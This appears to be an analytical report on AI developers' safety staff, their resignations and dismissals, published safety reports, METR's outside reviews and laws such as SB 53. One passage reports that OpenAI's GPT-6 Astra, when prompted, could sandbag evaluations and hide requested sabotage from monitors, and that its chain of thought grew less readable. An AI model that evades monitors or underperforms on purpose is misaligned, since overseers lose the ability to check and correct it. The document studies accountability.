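The ethics staff in these studies believed that product managers held the power. Smith and colleagues asked product managers about this in 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people in product management jobs. The managers saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders set. About 77% of survey respondents said that a lack of clarity about what responsibility means was a challenge in using generative AI responsibly.

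Some managers, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team was handling the matter. One of them, Peter, trusted that his colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. His answer suggests that a safety team can make other staff less careful.

Leadership seems to matter a great deal. Respondents whose leaders were committed to responsible AI had between about two and four times the odds of adopting each of the practices in the survey. Those whose company had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing, in which staff deliberately try to make a model fail. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, these odds would mean that about 43% of people with one did, so testing would be about nine times as common, not 14. The estimate is rough because only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done any adversarial testing. The policy may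 also not be what led to the testing, since companies that care about risk may adopt both.

Only a fifth of the survey respondents worked in information technology, and most of the interviewees in all three studies did not work on catastrophic risk. Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have some advantages over the people studied. When engineers asked ethics staff what score a model needed to count as fair, there was often no clear answer. Safety staff can point to a threshold in the safety framework instead of relying on charm. On matters the framework leaves out, such as emotional dependence, they are probably in much the same position as Dave and Kate.

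Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises a May 2025 article in The Atlantic, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the article, Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, told three directors in 2023 that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". The interviews are good evidence about particular events like this one, but they aren't a survey and don't show what share of the safety staff felt that managers listened to them.

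### People who left

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, so he knew what resources it had requested and received. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken second place to new products, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Later reports that the team never got the computing power it was promised support his account. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, though one would also expect someone with his concerns to go there. By late August, at least eight more researchers had left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

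David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, explained in The Atlantic in October 2026 why he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Mint quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. He objected to what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. He wanted AI developers to rely more on safety experts from other fields, such as nuclear engineering and aviation.

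OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before the essay appeared, suggests that safety findings can change a launch. But the cancellation doesn't address Robinson's complaint that the company discovers too many of its problems after the fact, which the Hugging Face breach supports. Robinson had spent years on the safety reports, so he had more reason than most people to think well of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but thought this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

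Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher rather than a member of a safety team, attracted far more attention. He had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry, in a post that drew more than 125 million views. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that improves itself.

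Coxon's account of Anthropic was milder than the post suggests. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he expected it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he found its safety efforts sincere but thought no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His testimony is therefore mainly an argument about competition, and provides little evidence that Anthropic ignored its safety staff. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and Anthropic had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

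Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026. When he left, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. But he didn't specify why he was leaving, so outsiders can't connect the remark to any decision.

### People who stayed

The clearest reports of influence from current staff come from companies where a release review is compulsory. Ahlawat and colleagues report that product teams at these companies had to pass several checkpoints, and named individuals approved each stage. Senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had cherry-picked its data. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before a release, although fixes that took longer got a lower priority.

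Ethics staff had often built these procedures themselves. One described an early period of "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part in an optional review. Executives later made the reviews mandatory, and teams came to treat them like the privacy and security checks they already had to pass. Because teams expected the review, they had to think about possible harms beforehand, an influence that a count of refusals would miss.

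Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by agreeing that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to have one. A senior employee could evidently say this in public and keep his job. His remarks are less useful for judging whether his team can stop or change a launch. Saachi Jain at OpenAI has a stronger claim to that influence, since her safety team supplied the test results behind the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

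Many others have spoken out without resigning. Over the summer of 2026, staff at several developers signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. One signatory, Jasmine Wang, who managed programmes on OpenAI's safety team, put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of employees at the leading developers. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a collection of reactions to later events by the blogger thezvi, reproduces her estimate. Signatories may have little influence over their own employers, or they may think that no company can slow down alone.

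Wang's colleague Mikita Balesni tried to change OpenAI's policy from inside. He wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, because monitoring depends on reading that chain of thought. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes how he circulated an outside proposal in a chat channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August 2026 he and others had written their own version, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI's research leaders later said publicly that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. Balesni had access to senior people and may have helped bring about that statement, but a statement of principle is much weaker than the agreement he wanted.

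Coxon came to think he might have done more by staying. At a Stanford event after his resignation, he said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and could imagine going back to do safety research, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. His doubts are reasonable, but within days of his resignation the leaders of rival developers were endorsing a slower pace, an effect that a junior researcher could hardly have achieved inside the company.

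### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on.

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI didn't say what information was involved. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing of three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement.

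According to the Hindustan Times report, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Security staff asked to see their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal for this purpose but that this wasn't its only reason. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

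Each of them recalls OpenAI giving a different reason for the firing. Korbak says the company told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations (The Indian Express, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*). Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

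OpenAI's denial has some support. All three had criticised the AI industry publicly in September and kept their jobs for some weeks afterwards. On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. A company can also have good reasons to protect its model designs. Anthropic gave METR's staff access much like an employee's, but excluded model architectures from what its employees should share with them.

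Suspicion of OpenAI is also reasonable. Korbak had argued internally for giving METR more access, and METR's report had embarrassed the company. OpenAI could let employees complain on social media and still punish them for helping outsiders check its conduct, because outside scrutiny threatens it more. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI treated the three fairly without knowing what information they supposedly mishandled.

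The dismissals affect other staff regardless of who is right about them. In a letter to OpenAI's board and several of its review bodies, the three fired researchers wrote that employees had been free to disagree openly and use outside experts, but that colleagues were now afraid to speak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes their proposals, which include keeping the promise to place outside auditors inside the company. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts for such auditors. Korbak also wants clear rules on how staff may talk to the auditors, which would take the company little effort and help employees who now have to guess what is allowed.

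OpenAI had fired researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on it. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it wasn't clear what information the company accused them of leaking.

### Whose accounts reach the public

From at least 2019, OpenAI also required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to disparage it or disclose confidential information, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Those shares were often most of what the company had paid them. The practice became public in May 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit the previous month, refused to sign and told a journalist at Vox. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known of the terms. The company then released most former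 employees from the terms.

The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied. The rise in public criticism since then may also overstate how much conditions have worsened, because people can now say things they might already have wanted to say in 2022.

Current employees have salaries and shares that depend on the company's success. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares there would have vested, so it is hard to argue that he spoke out for profit. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, which he jokingly accepted were "blood money", so leaving a company doesn't always end someone's financial interest in it.

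The staff who speak publicly are also unrepresentative. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, of whom 70 believe they influence decisions and 30 don't. If ten of the 30 resign and explain why in public, and only one of the 70 does, newspaper readers will see ten complaints and one favourable account, even though most of the staff believe they have influence. The company's own publications may give the opposite impression, because it chooses which employees appear in them. Anonymous interviews reduce this problem but don't remove it. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

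Testimony is more convincing when it goes against what we would expect from the speaker's position. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, even though he had just accused it of irresponsibility. Hubinger, who still works there, said it had no plan for the problem his own team studies. Specific claims are also stronger evidence than general ones, because other people can check whether a team received its computing power or a model skipped a review. The speaker's temperament can much more easily influence a claim that the culture is broken or healthy.

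Even candid employees may not know how much influence they have. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could describe in detail how they found and measured problems, but had little idea how product teams weighed their findings. Executives who approve launches know more, but they have the most to gain from saying they listened.

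## Do published safety reports make developers answerable to outsiders?

Developers publish system cards, risk reports and safety frameworks, so outsiders don't have to rely only on what employees tell them. Some of these documents include findings that embarrass the company. But a company can publish a lot and still not have to answer to anyone for its decisions.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but for an AI developer the forum could be a regulator, a court, an outside evaluator or the general public. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that consequences can also be positive,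 so rewards from customers for being careful would count too.

Accountability involves four steps: information, questioning, judgement and consequence. A regulator can't sensibly punish a company for a risk the regulator has never heard of, and an evaluator who finds a serious error achieves little if the company can ignore the finding. A system card on a company's website reports to the public at large. Bovens doubted that such reporting amounts to full accountability, since the public usually can't impose a sanction.

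### What companies disclose

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (Stanford University, 2025) reports an average score of 40 in the latest edition, from December 2025, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added new criteria and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

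The scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM. Stanford HAI, the institute behind the index, infers that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company cares about it, since incentives shared by the whole industry would have produced more similar scores. This edition came out just before California's reporting law took effect, so the next one should show whether the law made a difference. A high score doesn't mean a model is safe, because many of the criteria cover topics such as training data and environmental impact, which reveal little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

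The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to addressing that question. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using published material and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

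| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D− | F | F |

Eight of the nine companies did better on information sharing than overall, and Meta got the same grade for both. So in the experts' view, these companies are better at describing their safety work than at doing it. The difference is less convincing because the information grade doesn't measure only information. Two of its ten indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. The experts could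 also choose their own weights, and a secretive company will tend to lose marks in every area because the experts have less evidence to judge.

The index is more useful for its specific complaints. The experts couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release independently of its executives. They found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. They advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral the more basic advice to publish a full safety framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

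Some reports have come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its name for a short system card, about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. A hospital or school that adopted one of these models at launch did so without the developer's account of its risks.

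Even a punctual and honest report can be wrong, because a company can only disclose what it knows. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revealed that one of its misuse filters had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the document, points out that the company's earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons was therefore too favourable. Anyone who relied on the February report would have overestimated the protection. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming mistakes it could have kept to itself.

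The tests behind a report can also mislead readers. *Safety Washing*, a machine learning paper, argues that current evaluations systematically overestimate how safe language models are, and finds evidence of this in previously published results. If so, a company could report every score accurately and still leave readers too confident about its models' safety.

### Bad news on the day of the launch

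OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-6 Astra than a company mainly interested in publicity would volunteer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught. It could also sometimes hide sabotage that OpenAI had asked it to attempt.

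OpenAI published this on the day it released Astra, and gave several reasons for going ahead. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, and other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and it extended its monitoring to all customers' use of the model with tools.

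The drop in flags could mean that the model behaved better or that it had become better at hiding misbehaviour from the monitors. OpenAI's evidence favours the first explanation, since Astra evaded monitors mostly when told to. The extra monitoring is also weakened by relying partly on the chain of thought, which had become less informative.

Monitorability isn't one of the three categories OpenAI's safety framework tracks, so the worse result didn't cross any threshold that would have required the company to delay the release. Some outside testers had seen Astra earlier, but most people learned of the problem when the model was already on sale, so they couldn't object before OpenAI released it.

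The disclosure still lets researchers check whether the next model is even harder to monitor, and OpenAI can't later say it was unaware of the trend. But OpenAI didn't have to convince anyone outside the company before the launch.

### METR's questions

Unlike readers of a system card, outside evaluators can ask the developer for missing evidence. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has done this most extensively at Anthropic. According to an Associated Press story on NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment for the work, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them.

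In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy and other material. Two months later, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk. METR noted in an updated version that Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report in response.

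This exchange met most of Bovens's criteria for accountability. METR asked questions, Anthropic answered them, and METR published an unfavourable judgement that led the company to promise changes to the text. It isn't clear from METR's account whether Anthropic also changed how it handled the model.

METR also tried out a broader review, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the review, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, with a few exceptions noted in the report.

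In the autumn, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but the possibility of a veto could still have influenced what they chose to write.

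The second review, on research automation, was more awkward for Anthropic. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in its private report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two accounts and reports that Anthropic's internal central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

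If the true figure was 1.97, the public sentence was strictly true, but a reader would reasonably have taken "not yet" to mean that a doubling was some way off. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold for this danger, which it thought those models might already have crossed.

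On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's finding may have led Anthropic to make the statement sooner. But Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, had already said that a report on where the company stood was a few weeks away.

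### What Anthropic removed

METR published a larger study on the same day. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's staff didn't all agree on the estimate.

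The public can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. METR could tell readers that a redaction existed and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

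McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.

The second reason is a good argument against posting the evidence on the internet, but a much weaker one against showing it to a regulator or legislative committee that can keep it confidential. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the company to see the full report. Unless some such body sees the evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgement, an arrangement METR itself considers far from ideal. The remaining evidence is also fairly imprecise. Brinsa notes that the growth rate in Anthropic's benchmark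 index is between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how difficult the test questions are assumed to be.

Outsiders learned even less from METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR could publish only a broad summary and couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted, The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

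METR has shown that it will publish conclusions a developer dislikes. But it needs the developer's permission to begin, so a company that expects a bad review can decline, and one that takes part can still refuse particular requests. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but it hadn't done so for the August one, according to thezvi's article on that report. METR also can't impose a penalty, because an outsider needs the law to do that.

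### What the law can do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. Whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. According to the law firm O'Melveny, they must also report regularly to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This matters because developers use their most capable models internally long before customers see them.

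The law covers a narrow set of harms. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that makes thousands of teenagers emotionally dependent falls outside this definition.

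California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) lists the grounds as failing to publish a required document, making false statements about risk, and breaking one's own framework. The last ground makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding, though a company can still avoid the duty by keeping its promises vague. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who report safety concerns. They can sue, but Regulatory Oversight (2025) notes that a court can award them only an injunction and legal fees, so they couldn't recover lost salary under this provision.

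The first public dispute under SB 53 was about ambiguous wording in a developer's own safety framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said the requirement applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI had written the framework itself, and a regulator that always accepted a developer's reading of its own rules could enforce little.

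New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee these developers.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way of complying. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on a model by the time they put it on the market. This lets the AI Office read material that a company wouldn't publish, and ask about it.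 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but refusing doesn't exempt it from the Act.

| Law | What the developer must provide | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published framework and transparency reports; confidential summaries on internal use; incident reports | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports | State attorney general, alongside the new office | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
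| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports; answers to the Commission's requests | European Commission, since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's largest single fine is $1 million, which a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 18 minutes. A fine that size would barely matter to a company deciding whether to delay a major launch, although an attorney general could allege many violations at once. A 3% fine from the European Commission would be $900 million for the same company, and the Commission can also restrict a model's sale.

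California has also used older law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). With a subpoena, he can compel answers, which METR can't do. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing the information and had already strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

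On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The office calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. A company's public assurances about safety can therefore expose it to a penalty if the state can show that its conduct didn't match them.

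A senior official told Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for possible dangers to consumers (CNA, *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI*). But in 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and in September 2026 he and the heads of several AI companies signed a set of voluntary standards. If the federal government overrode SB 53, California would lose its power to hold developers to their own frameworks, and the voluntary standards wouldn't replace it.

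### Safety records in court

Private lawsuits can reveal information that companies never meant to publish. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nobody intervened.

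OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its protections. Whichever side is right, the flags show that OpenAI had a system that could recognise when a user was in danger. They also let the family argue that the company knew, or could have known, and did too little. A company without such a system would not have left a comparable record.

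The family also used documents that OpenAI had published voluntarily. In an amended complaint, they compared successive versions of the company's rules for how its models should behave and argued that OpenAI had loosened its instructions for conversations about suicide. Outsiders could notice the change because the rules were public, and they could demand an explanation in court.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The same lawsuit had revealed the staff emails about AI companions for minors, but the trial was mainly about children's safety on Meta's social networks. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said their apps had damaged her mental health, and awarded her $6 million. Meta said it would appeal against both verdicts.

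In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyers showed jurors a study in which Meta had surveyed teenagers and their parents and found that parental supervision had little connection with whether teenagers could control their social media use. Jurors could weigh this against the parental controls Meta had promoted. The trials concerned social media, so they don't settle how courts will treat AI models, but chat logs, test results and warnings from a safety team could be used as evidence in the same way in a case about a model.

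### The incentive not to look

A company's lawyers may conclude from these cases that studying a harm without fixing it can create the best evidence against the company, while never studying it leaves less evidence to find.

Other court filings suggest that Meta may have acted on this reasoning. According to documents that became public in November 2025, its researchers found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project. The plaintiffs accuse it of burying the result, while Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. In a separate case, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled in October 2025 that Meta couldn't keep certain legal advice secret, because there was reason to think its lawyers had told researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers.

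An invented example shows how the incentive works and what might change it. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to study a product that has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. Fixing the flaw would cost $15 million. Leaving it would lead to a $50 million lawsuit, which the company has a 60% chance of losing if its own study proves that it knew about the flaw, and a 20% chance if nothing does.

A company that cared only about money would not do the study, because skipping it has the lowest expected cost: 20% of 20% of $50 million, or $2 million. If the company does the study and fixes any flaw, the expected cost is $1 million plus 20% of $15 million, or $4 million. If it does the study and ignores the findings, the expected cost is $7 million.

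| Expected cost to the company | Present rules in the example | Studies can't be used in court | Courts treat failure to study as harshly as knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't study | $2 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Study and fix any flaw | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Study and ignore any flaw | $7 million | $3 million | $7 million |

One proposed remedy is to keep internal safety studies out of court, much as many American states protect hospitals' confidential reviews of medical errors. In the example, this lowers the cost of studying the flaw, but not enough for the company to do it, and the company would also save money by ignoring whatever it found. The protection would have to depend on the company fixing the flaw or reporting it to a regulator. It would also take evidence away from families like the Raines.

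In the example, making ignorance expensive works better, because the company then saves $2 million by studying the flaw and fixing it. American negligence law already does this to some extent, since a company can be liable for a danger it should have known about. But a plaintiff has to persuade a jury that a careful company would have run the test, which is difficult when few people in the field agree on which tests are needed. American courts also generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair as proof of negligence, which reduces the legal risk of fixing a known flaw.

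A law can also require the study outright, as the EU does for systemic risks. The company can still choose an easy test, so regulators would need to set a minimum standard or pick the evaluator. Giving outside researchers access to data is another option, because a company can't cancel their project when the results look bad.

The example leaves out that some flaws are also product defects. A company can make money by finding these, so it has reason to test for them whatever its lawyers advise. The incentive not to look for a harm is probably strongest where the harm keeps people using the product, as emotional dependence on a chatbot may.

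## Do internal safety bodies win trust and reduce pressure for regulation?

A company that chooses not to study a harm leaves outsiders with less evidence. Critics suspect safety teams and review boards of a related effect, which is that outsiders who know about them stop asking for evidence. The full accusation, the cover argument, has three premises:

1. Safety bodies make an AI developer look safer than it would look without them.
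2. A developer that looks safer faces less pressure from legislators, recruits, investors or the public.
3. The lost pressure would have prevented more harm than the bodies prevent.

If all three premises are true, the bodies do more harm than good, however hard their members work. But the argument fails if any one is false. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion only about 34%. The premises also have to be true of the same people, because a safety team that reassures job applicants but not legislators doesn't make a law less likely.

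### Who trusts a developer more because of its safety bodies?

Much of the research on trust is about outside checks. In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 people, chosen to match a national census, about AI systems with and without a label certifying that they were trustworthy. The label increased people's trust and their willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. In 12 interviews, they also found that a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance.

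The same year, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues published a survey of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. About three in four said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that came with assurances such as a code of conduct or oversight by an independent ethics board. People can't always predict what would change their minds, and a board that a company appoints from its own managers isn't independent. Still, the two studies make it plausible that a visible check earns some trust from people who never look into it.

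AI developers' safety bodies have earned them little public trust, if any. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. The developers published most of their safety frameworks in those years, but many more people also started using AI, which could explain the rise equally well. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 82% said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it.

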